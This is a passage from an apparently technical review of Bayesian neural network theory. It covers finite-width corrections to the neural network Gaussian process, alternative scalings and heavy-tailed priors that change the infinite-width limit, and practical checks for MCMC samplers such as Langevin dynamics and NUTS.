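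They also tested erf networks with ten outputs on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, using 250 units per layer and 500 examples. For regression on the class labels, the predicted test error was within 5% of the sampled value for one to five hidden layers. With a softmax likelihood, training accuracy rose from 93% with one hidden layer to over 99% with five, while test accuracy fell from 75% to 73.5%. The theory reproduced both trends, using a further Gaussian approximation for the non-Gaussian likelihood.

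In a convolutional erf network, a matrix of factors replaces Q because the data can reweight paths through the image. Finite width then appreciably changes the predictive mean on individual images, and the matrix theory reproduced much of this change in a four-layer network. In a fully connected network with one output and no noise, by contrast, Q cancels from the mean.

### Metastable states in deep ReLU networks

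At high load and low temperature, the ansatz can fail abruptly. Baglioni and colleagues found this in ReLU networks trained on the CIFAR-10 task at a load of 2.5 and T = 0.01. With up to five hidden layers, the losses followed the theory. With six or more, the sampler appeared to converge to the predicted losses, then moved suddenly to a state with much lower training and test losses and never returned.

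The first state is metastable, so it can look like equilibrium for a very long time. Langevin dynamics sometimes needed millions of steps to leave it, and the No-U-Turn sampler a few hundred of its much longer steps. Four samplers that explore the weights in different ways agreed on the final losses, so the effect is unlikely to come from one faulty algorithm. The drop became more pronounced when the width and the number of examples grew at a fixed load, and its mechanism is unknown.

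This has been demonstrated only for ReLU networks. The erf learning curves show no such drop at T = 0.1, but that noise variance is ten times larger, so deep erf networks may still have metastable states at T = 0.01. At such low noise, a sampler's agreement with the ansatz is therefore weak evidence, even if the chain looks stable, because the ReLU chains also agreed with the ansatz before they moved.

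### Letting the whole kernel change

Another group of theories tracks every entry of the P × P kernel in every layer. The version by Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, has explicit results for erf. It combines two recursions:

1. A forward recursion computes the kernel of each layer from the one below, as for the NNGP, but with a correction that depends on the labels.
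2. At the output, the mismatch between kernel and labels is the matrix B from the first-order correction for one hidden layer, computed with the current output kernel instead of the NNGP kernel.
3. A backward recursion carries B down the network. To leading order, each layer multiplies the entry for two different inputs by σ_w² E[φ′(Z)φ′(Z′)], which for nearly identical inputs is the slope χ that separates ordered from chaotic networks.
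4. The matrix that reaches a layer changes its kernel through the covariances between kernel entries. The changed kernels alter B, so one repeats the steps until the result is consistent.

Fischer and colleagues describe the full equations as exact when P and N grow in proportion, whereas Baglioni and colleagues regard them as a Gaussian approximation to the kernel's distribution. The disagreement has had little practical effect so far. For erf, Fischer and colleagues solve the equations only to first order in the correction, so their solution is limited to loads well below 1.

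They tested the theory on a noisy version of the "exclusive or" task with 100 input dimensions and 12 training examples, using networks with three hidden layers. They measured centred kernel alignment, which compares the output kernel with the label matrix yyᵀ and ignores overall scale. Sampled networks had a higher alignment than the NNGP, and the difference grew with smaller weight variances, narrower layers and more data. The theory predicted these trends, but with larger errors for the narrowest networks and the larger training sets. It also matched the alignment in networks with two hidden layers of 2,000 units trained on the digits 0 and 3.

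Fischer and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the kernel changes in more than its scale, contrary to theories based on a Gaussian equivalence. The result is good evidence about the hidden layers, but it is still consistent with a rescaled kernel for the outputs, as with one hidden layer. In deep linear networks, the hidden kernels also acquire a term proportional to yyᵀ, although the exact mixture for the outputs involves only QK. Helias and colleagues present both approaches and explain how they are connected.

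A short calculation shows how both can be true. Let m(x) be the noise-free NNGP prediction, which equals y_μ at the training inputs, and add c·m(x)m(x′) to the kernel. On the training set this adds c·yyᵀ. The prediction at a new input x′ becomes

(m(x′) + c·m(x′) y·K^(-1)y) / (1 + c y·K^(-1)y) = m(x′).

The kernel matrix now shows the pattern of the labels clearly, yet the predictive mean is the same as before.

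The full-kernel theory contributes most by predicting which prior variances let the hidden layers adapt. Fischer and colleagues examined erf networks with 20 hidden layers of 500 units and bias variance 0.05, for which the critical weight variance is about 1.38. The predicted adaptation peaked well below this value because it depends on the product of two effects. The backward signal travels furthest through the layers at the critical value, but a smaller weight variance shrinks the output kernel relative to the labels, which increases the mismatch B at the output. In sampled networks, the alignment also tended to increase as the weight variance fell towards this peak, and it dropped suddenly below it, where the signal no longer reached the early layers.

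The ansatz also predicts a larger correction when the prior outputs are too small for the labels, since s is then large. However, it does not describe how the change is distributed over the layers or which inputs a hidden layer learns to group together. Fischer and colleagues' theory describes these hidden kernels, but they leave the distribution of predictions to future work, so the theory does not yet give a test error to compare with the ansatz.

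The two methods also differ greatly in the computation and memory they need. With 500 examples, each kernel has 125,250 distinct entries, so ten hidden layers have 1.25 million unknown entries, more than twice the number of weights in a network with 784 inputs and ten layers of 200 units. The first-order correction also needs the covariance between every pair of entries. Storing all of these takes about 16 billion numbers per layer, compared with about 6,000 for the 12 examples of the "exclusive or" task. For predicting losses at loads near 1, the ansatz is the only one of the two methods with both a solution that takes little computation and tests on deep erf networks.

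### LP/N as an effective depth

The noise-free equation for q also shows how depth and load combine. The following values of Q are for s = 4:

| Hidden layers | P/N = 0.01 | P/N = 0.1 | P/N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 1.55 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 2.20 | 3.53 |

Ten layers at a load of 0.01 need almost the same correction as one layer at a load of 0.1. When the load is small and there are many layers, the equation becomes

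log Q = (LP/N)(s/Q − 1),

so depth, data and width matter only through LP/N. If LP/N is small, Q is about 1 + (LP/N)(s − 1). If it is very large, Q approaches s, the scale at which the labels are most probable. This agrees with a result of Hanin and Zlokapa for linear networks, in which an infinitely deep network with a fixed prior has the same posterior as a shallow one whose prior maximises the marginal likelihood.

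For an ordinary erf network, K and s also change with depth, so LP/N measures the size of the finite-width correction but does not determine the prediction. The infinite-width kernel may lose its dependence on the inputs after many layers, however small LP/N is. Theorists avoid this problem when studying the joint limit by "shaping" the activation, replacing φ(z) with m·φ(z/m), where φ has slope 1 at the origin. As m grows, each layer becomes closer to linear, and the nonlinearity builds up slowly over many layers.

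*Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (Hanin and Jiang, May 2026) uses shaping to extend the theory to nonlinear networks. Hanin and Jiang choose m² proportional to N/P. For 1,000 units, 100 examples and a proportionality constant of 1, m is about 3.2, which makes the cubic term of erf ten times weaker than usual. Their theorem applies to a fixed data set as L and N grow in proportion. In this limit, the random kernel follows a stochastic differential equation with the layer number as time, and the posterior's normalising constant converges to the one computed from this equation. They let P grow only afterwards, assuming it stays below the input dimension and the inputs' kernel matrix is well conditioned. They expect the order of the limits not to matter but have not proved it.

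To first order in LP/N and without noise, the predictive mean in this model is that of the shaped network's infinite-width kernel. Finite width multiplies the predictive variance by 1 + (LP/N)(s − 1), the same factor the Wishart ansatz gives. This agreement supports the ansatz for weakly nonlinear networks with small LP/N. The calculation does not cover ordinary erf layers or loads near 1.

Hanin and Jiang also ask whether depth makes the labels more probable under the model. For nearly perpendicular inputs and an odd activation such as erf, the nonlinear terms in their criterion cancel when each input's first pre-activation has variance 1. The remaining first-order change in the log marginal likelihood, per example and per unit of LP/N, is

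(1/4) [ ȳ²/(1 + T)² − 1/(1 + T) ]²,

where ȳ² is the mean square of the labels. This is never negative, so a little depth does no harm by this measure, and it makes no difference if ȳ² = 1 + T, the size that the prior expects. For larger input variances the nonlinear term returns, and it counts against depth when the labels are larger than expected.

First-order results in LP/N cannot describe the deepest networks in the experiments, where LP/N reached about 25. Baglioni and colleagues point to their ReLU runs on Gaussian inputs, where the measured loss crossed the NNGP curve at about three hidden layers, as the ansatz predicted. A first-order correction proportional to LP/N cannot reproduce this crossing because it always stays on the same side of the curve.

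In *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (2025), Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues rigorously bound how errors grow with depth in a narrower setting, teacher–student problems in which the student knows the correct prior and noise level. They replace the network's layers one at a time with simpler linear ones, and each replacement adds an error. Baglioni and colleagues give the resulting bound as order L/√N. For ten layers of 200 units, L/√N is 0.7 before any constants, so the bound guarantees little at that size. Baglioni and colleagues expect deviations from their ansatz to grow in proportion to L on general data too, though perhaps with a different dependence on N and P. If so, the close agreement on MNIST and CIFAR-10 may not hold in networks deeper than the ones they sampled.

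## Priors and scalings that lead to a different limit

All the errors described so far disappear as the width N grows with the data set fixed. Some modelling choices cause an error that remains at any width, because they make the network converge to something other than the NNGP posterior. These choices are easy to miss because each changes only a scale factor or one line of the prior.

| Choice | Assumption it breaks | Limit for a fixed data set |
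|---|---|---|
| Dividing the output by a further √N and the noise variance by N | The likelihood is the same at every width | A single function, with a kernel that depends on the labels |
| Giving a whole layer one random variance | Hidden units contribute independently | A Student-t process |
| Using readout weights with infinite variance | Each contribution has finite variance | A stable, non-Gaussian process |

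### Why mean-field scaling changes the hidden units

Mean-field scaling replaces the factor N^(-1/2) in the output by 1/N:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ v_i φ(u_i·x + a_i).

The prior variance of the output is now K(x, x)/N. If the noise variance stayed at T, the prior would become much narrower than the noise as N grows, and the data would have almost no effect on the posterior. Theorists therefore divide the noise variance by N as well.

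Multiplying everything by √N gives an equivalent network with standard scaling and noise variance T, but with labels √N·y instead of y. As the network widens, these labels become increasingly unlikely under the prior. In the first-order formula for the posterior density of a hidden unit, the correction has a factor 1/N and a term quadratic in the labels. With the rescaled labels, the quadratic term grows like N and cancels the 1/N factor, so the change in each unit's distribution does not vanish as the network widens.

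Both changes are necessary. With standard scaling and noise variance T/N, the network can still fit the labels easily, and for a fixed data set with an invertible kernel matrix the posterior should approach the noise-free NNGP posterior.

The same effect appears in the size of the readout weights. If the hidden units keep their random initial weights, the readout weights need a mean square of at least about y·K^(-1)y to fit the labels, with K computed for σ_v = 1. This minimum is of order P, compared with P/N under standard scaling. If the hidden units respond to the classes, readout weights of order 1 are enough. A prior that penalises large readout weights therefore favours hidden units that have learned the task.

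### Discrete patterns in sigmoidal networks

In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) give the most detailed account of what the hidden units learn. They let N, P and the input dimension grow together and give the readout weights prior variance 1/P. Without this reduction in variance, the readout weights would grow with P and partly undo the mean-field scaling. Their sigmoidal activation is (1 + erf(√π z/2))/2, which is close to logistic(2z).

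They found that the units in the last hidden layer fall into a few groups. Units in a group have the same readout weights and respond to the same classes. The explanation for one output and perpendicular inputs has four steps.

1. Fitting the labels imposes one constraint per training example, with a multiplier t_μ for each. Once the multipliers are known, the units are independent of one another.
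2. Averaging over a unit's pre-activations leaves a density for its readout weight v, with log p(v) = −Pv²/2 + Σ log E[exp(v t_μ φ(z))] up to a constant.
3. Both terms are of order P, so as P grows the density concentrates at the values of v where their sum is largest.
4. If φ is linear, the second term is also proportional to v², so no particular non-zero value stands out, and the readout weights have a Gaussian distribution. If φ saturates, the second term grows no faster than |v|, so the sum has its maxima at definite finite values.

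Suppose half the labels are +1 and half are −1, the pre-activations have variance 1, and there is no noise. Solving for the multipliers gives two equal groups of units, with readout weights of about +2.3 and −2.3. A unit in the first group has an average activation of 0.94 on the positive class and 0.06 on the negative class, and these averages are reversed in the second group. The derivation is not rigorous, because it applies a large-P approximation to an integral over P multipliers, but van Meegen and Sompolinsky's samples from the posterior agree closely with their theory.

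Their main toy task has 500 training examples in three classes, split into a half, a quarter and a quarter. The inputs are orthogonal and the classes are assigned at random, so there is nothing to generalise. The network has one hidden layer of 500 units and three outputs. The target is 1 for the correct class and a smaller number for the other two, and the activation patterns that appear depend on this smaller number. In the table, 1-1-0 means that a unit is active for the first two classes and inactive for the third.

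| Target for the wrong classes | Patterns among the hidden units |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1-0-0, 0-1-0, 0-0-1, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.3 | 1-0-0, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.4 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.5 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1, and 1-1-1 in a small fraction of units |

An apparently harmless choice of how to code the labels thus changes what the hidden layer represents.

With the wrong-class target at 0.5, van Meegen and Sompolinsky found that raising the temperature, and hence the noise, gradually weakened the patterns, which vanished above a critical temperature. In the two-class example, this happens because, with noise, each multiplier equals the remaining error at its training example divided by T. A high temperature therefore keeps the multipliers small, and the term −Pv²/2 then holds every readout weight near zero. The critical value of T in this example is the prior standard deviation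 of a unit's activation, 0.32. But T is the temperature before division by N, so the actual noise variance at the transition is only 0.32/N, or 0.00065 for 500 units. Above this variance, the network barely fits the labels.

The patterns also affect sampling. Units in the last hidden layer never changed groups during a run, because regions of very low probability separate the possible readout weights. A Markov chain therefore explores only one of the many equivalent assignments of units to groups. This doesn't affect predictions, which are the same for every assignment, but a trace plot of a single weight will make the sampler look stuck. In a network with two hidden layers, units in the first layer did switch patterns.

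One can check for such patterns by plotting a histogram of the readout weights, which will have a few narrow peaks if the patterns are present, and by plotting the hidden activations with the training examples sorted by class. The hidden-layer kernel is not a sufficient check because it looks similar for linear, sigmoidal and ReLU networks, even though only a few very active units carry the class information in ReLU networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce patterns this clear. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also obtained them without noise, but they consider it crucial that the penalty on the readout weights grows with the size of the data set, which they believe is uncommon in practice.

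### Lower variance, but a similar mean

Clear patterns on the training data do not guarantee better predictions. On three MNIST digits, with 100 units and 100 examples, van Meegen and Sompolinsky's sigmoidal network had a lower test error than the Gaussian process. Most of the improvement came from lower predictive variance, though the mean was also slightly better. On three CIFAR-10 classes with 100 examples, the patterns did not carry over to test images, and the error was high.

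Baglioni and colleagues compared the two scalings in 2026. They used ReLU networks with four hidden layers and 1,000 images of cars and planes, with noise variance 0.1 under standard scaling and 0.1/N under mean-field scaling. Mean-field scaling reduced the test error substantially. They split this error into the error of the predictive mean and the predictive variance. The error of the mean was similar under both scalings, and almost all of the reduction came from lower predictive variance.

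Their equivalent Wishart ansatz, which multiplies the NNGP kernel by a single factor Q, predicted the test error under both scalings. At a width of 4,000, mean-field scaling divides the prior kernel by 4,000, and conditioning on the labels then multiplies it by Q = 238.5, leaving it at 6% of the standard NNGP kernel. This rescaling cancels from the noise-free mean but not from the variance, which explains the pattern in the errors. The hidden layer's own kernel still showed a clear block for each class, so the layer had learned the classes.

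The ansatz also shows how the effect depends on depth. Mean-field scaling multiplies the label statistic by N, so the noise-free equation gives Q ≈ (Ps)^(L/(L+1)) when Ps is large, where s is the statistic's value under standard scaling. The predictive variance is Q/N times that of the NNGP. With P = N = 1,000 and s = 1, this factor is 3% for one hidden layer and 25% for four. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky derived the same dependence on P, N and L for linear networks whose readout variance does not shrink with P.

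Mean-field scaling is equivalent to dividing the readout variance by N. In an ordinary Gaussian process, a smaller readout variance also reduces the predictive variance without changing the noise-free mean. A lower average error under mean-field scaling is therefore weak evidence that the learned features are useful. The comparison covers ReLU networks on one task, and Baglioni and colleagues leave open the possibility that the means differ on other tasks.

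These results do not contradict the discrete patterns, which Baglioni and colleagues attribute to scaling the outputs down even further than mean-field scaling does. In the calculation for perpendicular inputs, the exponent grows with P because the prior variance is 1/P. If the variance stays of order 1, so does the exponent, and the sharp peaks disappear.

### A sharpened likelihood with a fixed data set

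Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito studied the same scaling in *Beyond NNGP*, but with a fixed data set and a fixed readout variance. They describe the scaling as dividing the outputs by √N and raising the likelihood to the power N. They use large-deviation theory, which gives the exponential rate at which the probability of an unusual event falls.

The prior probability that the last hidden layer has a kernel close to some matrix G is about exp(−N·R(G)). The rate R is zero at the NNGP kernel K and positive elsewhere. With an ordinary likelihood and a fixed data set, this cost keeps the kernel at K. With the sharpened likelihood, the data also contribute an exponent proportional to N, and the posterior concentrates on the kernel that minimises

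R(G) + (1/2) y·(G + I)^(-1) y.

The minimum cannot be at K unless all the labels are zero. Since K minimises R, a small change in G around K leaves R unchanged to first order. The second term changes to first order, because a larger kernel makes the labels easier to fit, so some small shift away from K lowers the total. This shift persists at any width, and the predictions concentrate on a single function instead of keeping a spread of order 1.

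For a single training target and erf units with pre-activation variance 1, σ_v = 1 and no output bias, the kernel at the training input is K = 0.465. If the target is 3, the selected kernel is about 0.65, and the prediction at that input rises from 0.95 to 1.18. If the target is 1, the kernel rises only to 0.49 and the prediction from 0.317 to 0.330.

*Beyond NNGP* includes three numerical experiments with tanh, all with one hidden layer and one input:

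- **The prior.** At the input x = 3, the rate function for the output was smoother for tanh than for ReLU, whose rate function was far from quadratic. One reason is that the kernel of a tanh network is bounded, so a very large output always has a cost at least proportional to its square.
- **The posterior.** The training data were six points from a step function that jumps from 0 to 1. Conditioning on them shifted the rate function at x = 3 and changed its width.
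- **The most probable prediction.** As x went from −4 to 4, the tanh network's prediction rose smoothly from near 0 and levelled off. The ReLU network's prediction rose more steeply and continued past 1. Neither curve passed exactly through the training points.

The comparisons with the NNGP used only ReLU. The tanh results therefore show that the theory can be computed for a saturating activation, but they do not show how far a tanh network's predictions depart from the NNGP's. In a ReLU network of 128 units, the posterior at x = 5 had mean 1.94 and standard deviation 0.19 with the sharpened likelihood, compared with mean 1.88 and standard deviation 1.98 with standard scaling. Dividing the outputs by √128 would by itself reduce the standard deviation from 1.98 to 0.17. Scale therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two posteriors at this input, and the mean changes little.

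One can check whether a model belongs to this class by writing its prior output variance and noise variance as functions of N. If both shrink like 1/N while the labels keep their size, the NNGP is the wrong limit. A practical warning sign is a label that lies many prior standard deviations from zero, and more as the network widens. The dependence on N may be hidden in the code, for example in a loss multiplied by the width or a width-dependent weight-decay coefficient.

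### One random variance for a whole layer

When all the readout weights share one random variance, as in the inverse-gamma example that Williams considered, widening the layer does not average out that variance. Caporali, Favaro and Trevisan (2025) derived the limiting posterior in *Student-t Processes as Infinite-Width Limits of Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks*.

Their prior uses one random variable, σ², as the variance of the readout weights (before division by the width), the output bias and the observation noise. σ² has an inverse-gamma distribution with shape g and scale h, so 1/σ² has a gamma distribution with shape g and rate h. All variances in the earlier layers are fixed.

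Let K′ be the NNGP kernel for σ² = 1, including the output bias, and let k′ be the vector of its values between a new input x′ and the training inputs. For known σ², the limit is a Gaussian process with kernel σ²K′ and noise variance σ². Its posterior mean does not depend on σ², which cancels, and its posterior variance is proportional to σ². Averaging over the posterior of σ² gives a Student-t distribution with 2g + P degrees of freedom and

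centre = k′·(K′ + I)^(-1) y

squared scale = [ (2h + y·(K′ + I)^(-1) y) / (2g + P) ] × [ K′(x′, x′) − k′·(K′ + I)^(-1) k′ ].

The predictive distribution has the same centre as that of a Gaussian process whose noise variance equals its readout variance, but its scale, unlike a Gaussian process's, depends on the targets. In the two-input erf example with g = 3 and h = 2, a single target of 1 at x gives a predictive variance of 0.76 at x′. A target of 3 raises it to 1.32, because a larger target makes larger values of σ² more probable. A Gaussian process with σ² fixed at its prior mean of 1 has variance 0.87 in both cases.

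The heavy tails matter mainly when there are few examples. With g = 3, the excess kurtosis is 2 for one example and 0.06 for 100. With a large data set, the result is close to a Gaussian process whose overall scale has been estimated from the data. The kernel is rescaled similarly at a fixed load, where Pacelli and colleagues also found a Student-t form.

Caporali and colleagues proved that the Wasserstein distance between the network's posterior and this limit is at most of order 1/√N, where N is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Their proof requires h to be larger than almost twice the sum of the squared targets. This is restrictive because, with 100 targets of ±1, h must be about 200, and g must then be about 201 for σ² to have prior mean 1, which makes the process almost Gaussian. The condition is needed only for the rate. The argument for convergence with a fixed likelihood applies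 at each value of σ², and averaging over σ² gives the Student-t limit for any positive g and h.

They also sampled the posterior of erf networks with two hidden layers at widths from 1 to 128, and the samples approached the Student-t process as the width grew. Convergence looked slower than for networks with fixed variances, which they attribute to larger constants in the error bound and possibly to their sampling method. The two sets of networks also had different weight variances, which may have contributed.

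If the readout and noise variances have independent priors, one can still average the Gaussian process predictions over both, but the average has no simple formula. A random scale that multiplies every weight in a layer is a sign that a model's limit is not a single Gaussian process.

### A random variance for each unit

*Simulating Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi, 2025) studies networks in which each hidden unit j has its own independent random variance V_j, shared by all the weights leaving that unit. These weights are dependent because a large V_j tends to make them all large in magnitude.

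The limit depends on the sum of the variances V_j over the layer's N units. If each V_j is 1/N times a random number with a finite mean, the sum converges to a constant by the law of large numbers, and the ordinary NNGP limit still holds. If a few V_j stay large as N grows, the sum remains random. The limiting kernel then has a fixed part, which is a multiple of the usual expectation E[φ(Z)φ(Z′)], and a random part contributed by the individual units with large variances.

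In this case the prior is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels. Apollonio and colleagues proved that, with Gaussian noise, the limiting posterior is also a mixture of Gaussians, provided the random kernel matrix of the last layer is invertible with probability 1. The data can therefore change the kernel even at infinite width, by giving some members of the mixture more weight. If the network has several outputs, they also stay dependent, because they share the random kernel. The underlying theorem for the prior takes the layers to infinite width one at a time.

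### Weights with infinite variance

Heavy-tailed readout weights are the best-known case in which individual units stay important. The central limit theorem relies on no single term contributing an appreciable share of the sum. The largest of 1,000 Gaussian readout weights typically accounts for about 1% of their sum of squares, whereas the largest Cauchy weight accounts for at least half on average, no matter how many units there are.

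The natural limits for such sums are the stable distributions. A symmetric stable variable v has characteristic function E[exp(itv)] = exp(−c|t|^γ), with 0 < γ ≤ 2. The Gaussian has γ = 2, the Cauchy distribution has γ = 1, and the variance is infinite whenever γ < 2. The sum of N independent copies grows like N^(1/γ), so the output needs the factor N^(-1/γ) instead of N^(-1/2). With Cauchy weights and the factor N^(-1/2), the output would grow like √N.

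The limit for a bounded activation takes three steps.

1. Hold the hidden units fixed, and let φ_i be the vector of unit i's activations at n inputs. The outputs then have characteristic function exp(−(c/N) Σ |t·φ_i|^γ).
2. By the law of large numbers, the average of |t·φ_i|^γ over the units converges to its expectation.
3. The limiting characteristic function is exp(−c E|t·φ|^γ), which defines a stable process.

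For γ = 2 the exponent is quadratic in t and involves only the covariances, so the limit is the NNGP. For smaller γ the covariances do not exist, so no kernel can summarise the process. Der and Lee proved this limit for one hidden layer in 2005, and Peluchetti and colleagues extended it to deep networks in 2020.

Prediction is still possible, because a symmetric stable variable is a Gaussian variable multiplied by the square root of a random variance. Loría and Bhadra (2023), in *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks*, use this for networks with one hidden layer of sign units. At n inputs, such a unit can produce only a limited number of patterns τ_ℓ of +1 and −1, each with some probability q_ℓ. Given an independent positive stable variable s_ℓ for each pattern, the noisy targets are Gaussian with covariance matrix

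Σ s_ℓ q_ℓ^(2/γ) τ_ℓ τ_ℓᵀ + T·I,

up to the overall scale of the weights. When γ = 2, every s_ℓ equals 1 and the matrix is fixed. When γ is smaller, the s_ℓ are random and the data change their distribution, so patterns that match the targets gain weight. Loría and Bhadra sample the s_ℓ by MCMC and apply the Gaussian process formulas to each sample.

A few units with very large weights also produce visible jumps in the functions, whereas in the Gaussian limit each unit's step is too small to see. In experiments with one- and two-dimensional inputs, Loría and Bhadra predicted functions with jumps better than Gaussian processes and finite Bayesian networks did. The method suits low-dimensional problems, because the number of patterns grows like n^d for n inputs of dimension d. For 100 inputs, this is about 10,000 patterns in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten. The method also depends on sign units,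 which produce finitely many activation vectors on those inputs, while an erf unit can produce a continuous range.

If the readout weights are independent Student-t variables with more than two degrees of freedom, their variance is finite and the NNGP limit holds, although convergence may be slow when the number is close to two. With fewer than two, the limit is stable and non-Gaussian. One check for any prior is to draw networks at several widths and record the largest unit's share of the sum of squared contributions to the output. If this share does not fall towards zero as the width grows, the NNGP is not the limit. The check does not detect a random variance shared by the whole layer, because this scales all the contributions together. Each unit's share then falls to zero, but the sum of squares continues to vary from draw to draw.

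## Testing the approximation against the network's own posterior

A model with standard scaling and finite-variance priors has the NNGP as its limit, but a particular network may still be far from it. Sampling the network's posterior and comparing it with the Gaussian process tests this directly. Rejection sampling is exact but works only for tiny data sets, so most tests use Markov chains, whose errors can be as large as the effect of finite width. A test should therefore check the model's scaling and priors, and the sampler's accuracy, before comparing the posteriors.

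1. **Match the models.** Give the network and the Gaussian process the same prior variances, noise variance and activation.
2. **Try the sampler on a solvable case.** Replace the activation with the identity and keep everything else. The exact posterior of a linear network is an average over a single scalar, so the correct answer is known at any width.
3. **Vary the width with P fixed.** Sample at four or five widths, each twice the last, using the same examples.
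4. **Vary the width with P/N fixed.** Include the width and training set size of the network that is actually of interest.
5. **Compare the predictive distributions.** Look at means, variances, tails and the joint distribution over many test inputs.

With P fixed and one hidden layer, the difference from the NNGP should fall roughly like 1/N once N is well above P. If it does not, the two models probably do not match. With P/N fixed, the difference usually levels off at a value predicted by the rescaling factor q, but it can also drift because the label statistic s = y·K^(-1)y/P may depend on P. For the ReLU kernel on cars and planes from CIFAR-10, Baglioni and colleagues found in 2026 that s grew roughly like P^0.3, about doubling with each tenfold increase in P.

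### Matching the prior and the noise

Sampling code usually works with a loss rather than a likelihood. If weight w_j has prior variance σ_j², the posterior is proportional to exp(−E/T) with

E(w) = (1/2) Σ (y_μ − f(x_μ))² + (T/2) Σ w_j²/σ_j².

Common software conventions can break this match. Many libraries average the squared errors over the P examples and leave out the factor 1/2, which changes the noise variance from T to PT/2. With 1,000 examples and T = 0.01, the noise variance is then 5 instead of 0.01. A fixed weight-decay coefficient also makes the prior variance proportional to T, so runs at different temperatures have different priors.

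Drawing 10,000 networks from the prior and comparing the variances of their outputs with K easily reveals errors in the kernel. For one hidden layer, the two should agree to within about 1.4% at every width. Omitting one of the two factors of 2 under the square root in the arcsine formula, for example, raises the diagonal entry of the two-input example from 0.465 to 0.608, which this check would detect.

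### Langevin dynamics

The Langevin update is a step of gradient descent with added noise:

w ← w − η∇E(w) + √(2Tη) ξ,

where η is the step size and ξ is a vector of fresh standard Gaussians. At a finite step size, the long-run distribution of w differs from the posterior by an error proportional to η.

A quadratic loss shows where the error comes from. In a direction where E has curvature h, each update multiplies w by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance 2Tη. The long-run variance is

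(T/h) / (1 − ηh/2),

while the correct value is T/h. The chain is unstable when ηh exceeds 2. For small steps the excess variance is about ηT/2 in every direction, so it grows with temperature. This fits the experience of Baglioni and colleagues in 2024, who saw large step-size errors near T = 0.5 and negligible ones near T = 0.01. The usual check is to halve η and repeat the run. Because the error is linear in η, twice the half-step result minus the full-step result cancels most of it.

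The chain mixes slowly at low temperatures. Its dependence on a starting value decays over about 1/(ηh) updates, and h is T/σ² in directions that only the prior constrains. With η = 0.001 and σ² = 1, this is 10,000 updates at T = 0.1 and 100,000 at T = 0.01. Independent values are about twice that many updates apart, so a run of 10 million updates at T = 0.01 contains only about 50 of them in each such direction. The predictive variance at a new input depends heavily on these directions, so it converges more slowly than the training loss.

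The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm removes the step-size bias. It treats each update as a proposal and accepts it with probability

min(1, p(w′|D) g(w′→w) / (p(w|D) g(w→w′))),

where g is the density of proposing one point from the other. With η = 0.001, Baglioni and colleagues' acceptance rate in 2026 was about 80% for five hidden layers and 40% for ten. At a fixed step size, the rate falls to zero as the width grows.

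Another exact method, the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson algorithm, uses no gradients. From the current weights w, it proposes √(1 − δ²) w + δξ, where ξ is a fresh draw from the prior, and its acceptance probability depends only on the likelihood. This makes it a useful independent check, but it is slow. At the published setting of δ = 0.002, even a chain that accepted every proposal would need about 500,000 steps for its correlation with the starting weights to fall to 1/e.

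### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the no-U-turn rule

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle moving in the potential U(w) = E(w)/T. Each iteration has four steps.

1. Draw a momentum r, with one standard Gaussian entry per weight.
2. Follow the motion for many small steps of size ε. Each step sets r ← r − (ε/2)∇U(w), then w ← w + εr, then r ← r − (ε/2)∇U(w) again.
3. Compute the change in total energy, U(w) + ‖r‖²/2. For exact motion it would be zero.
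4. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(−change)), and otherwise stay at the starting point.

The acceptance step makes the method exact at any step size, as long as the chain still moves. The method also travels much further per gradient than Langevin dynamics, because momentum keeps it moving the same way. In a direction that only the prior constrains, with variance 1, a trajectory of length π/2 gives an independent value. This takes about 1,600 gradients at ε = 0.001, while Langevin dynamics needs 100,000 updates to relax at T = 0.01 and η = 0.001.

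The trajectory length is difficult to set by hand because the chain becomes a random walk if the trajectory is too short, and the particle turns back if it is too long. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) extends the trajectory forwards and backwards in time, doubling it at each stage, and stops when continuing at either end would bring the two ends closer together. If w₊ and w₋ are the ends and r₊ and r₋ are their momenta, this happens when (w₊ − w₋)·r₊ or (w₊ − w₋)·r₋ becomes negative. The sampler then picks a point from the trajectory in a way that preserves the posterior.

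Signs of failure are a low acceptance rate, sudden large changes in energy (called divergences), and trajectories that keep reaching the software's length limit. Low acceptance and divergences call for a smaller ε. Repeatedly reaching the length limit means the chain is close to a random walk, so it needs a higher limit or a better scaling of the weights.

### Error bars, independent chains and cost

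Successive samples in the chain are correlated, so dividing their standard deviation by the square root of their number gives an error bar that is too small. The blocking method corrects this by splitting the chain into blocks, averaging within each block and computing the standard error from the block averages. The estimated standard error rises with block length and levels off once the blocks are effectively independent. If τ is the autocorrelation time, a chain of n samples estimates the mean as precisely as n/(2τ) independent samples would.

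In one of their 2026 runs, Baglioni and colleagues used a ReLU network with five hidden layers, T = 0.01, η = 0.001 and prior variance 2. The estimate levelled off for blocks longer than 500,000 updates. The quadratic calculation gives a relaxation time of 200,000 updates for these settings, so this is roughly the block length we would expect. If the curve never levels off, the run is too short and its error bar is still an underestimate.

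A single chain gives no information about regions it never visited, so several chains should start from different weights. The Gelman–Rubin statistic R̂ compares them. For long chains, R̂ is about √(1 + B/W), where B is the variance of the chain averages and W is the average variance within a chain. It should be computed for the outputs at test inputs rather than for the weights, because many weight settings give the same outputs.

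Baglioni and colleagues found an R̂ of 1.4 in a difficult run with mean-field scaling, which means that the chain averages differed by about as much as samples within a chain. Even an R̂ of 1.01 allows each chain average to be off by about 14% of a posterior standard deviation, which could hide a small effect of finite width. They averaged R̂ over the test inputs, but reporting the largest value as well is safer, because a minority of inputs in the mean-field run showed much larger discrepancies than the rest.

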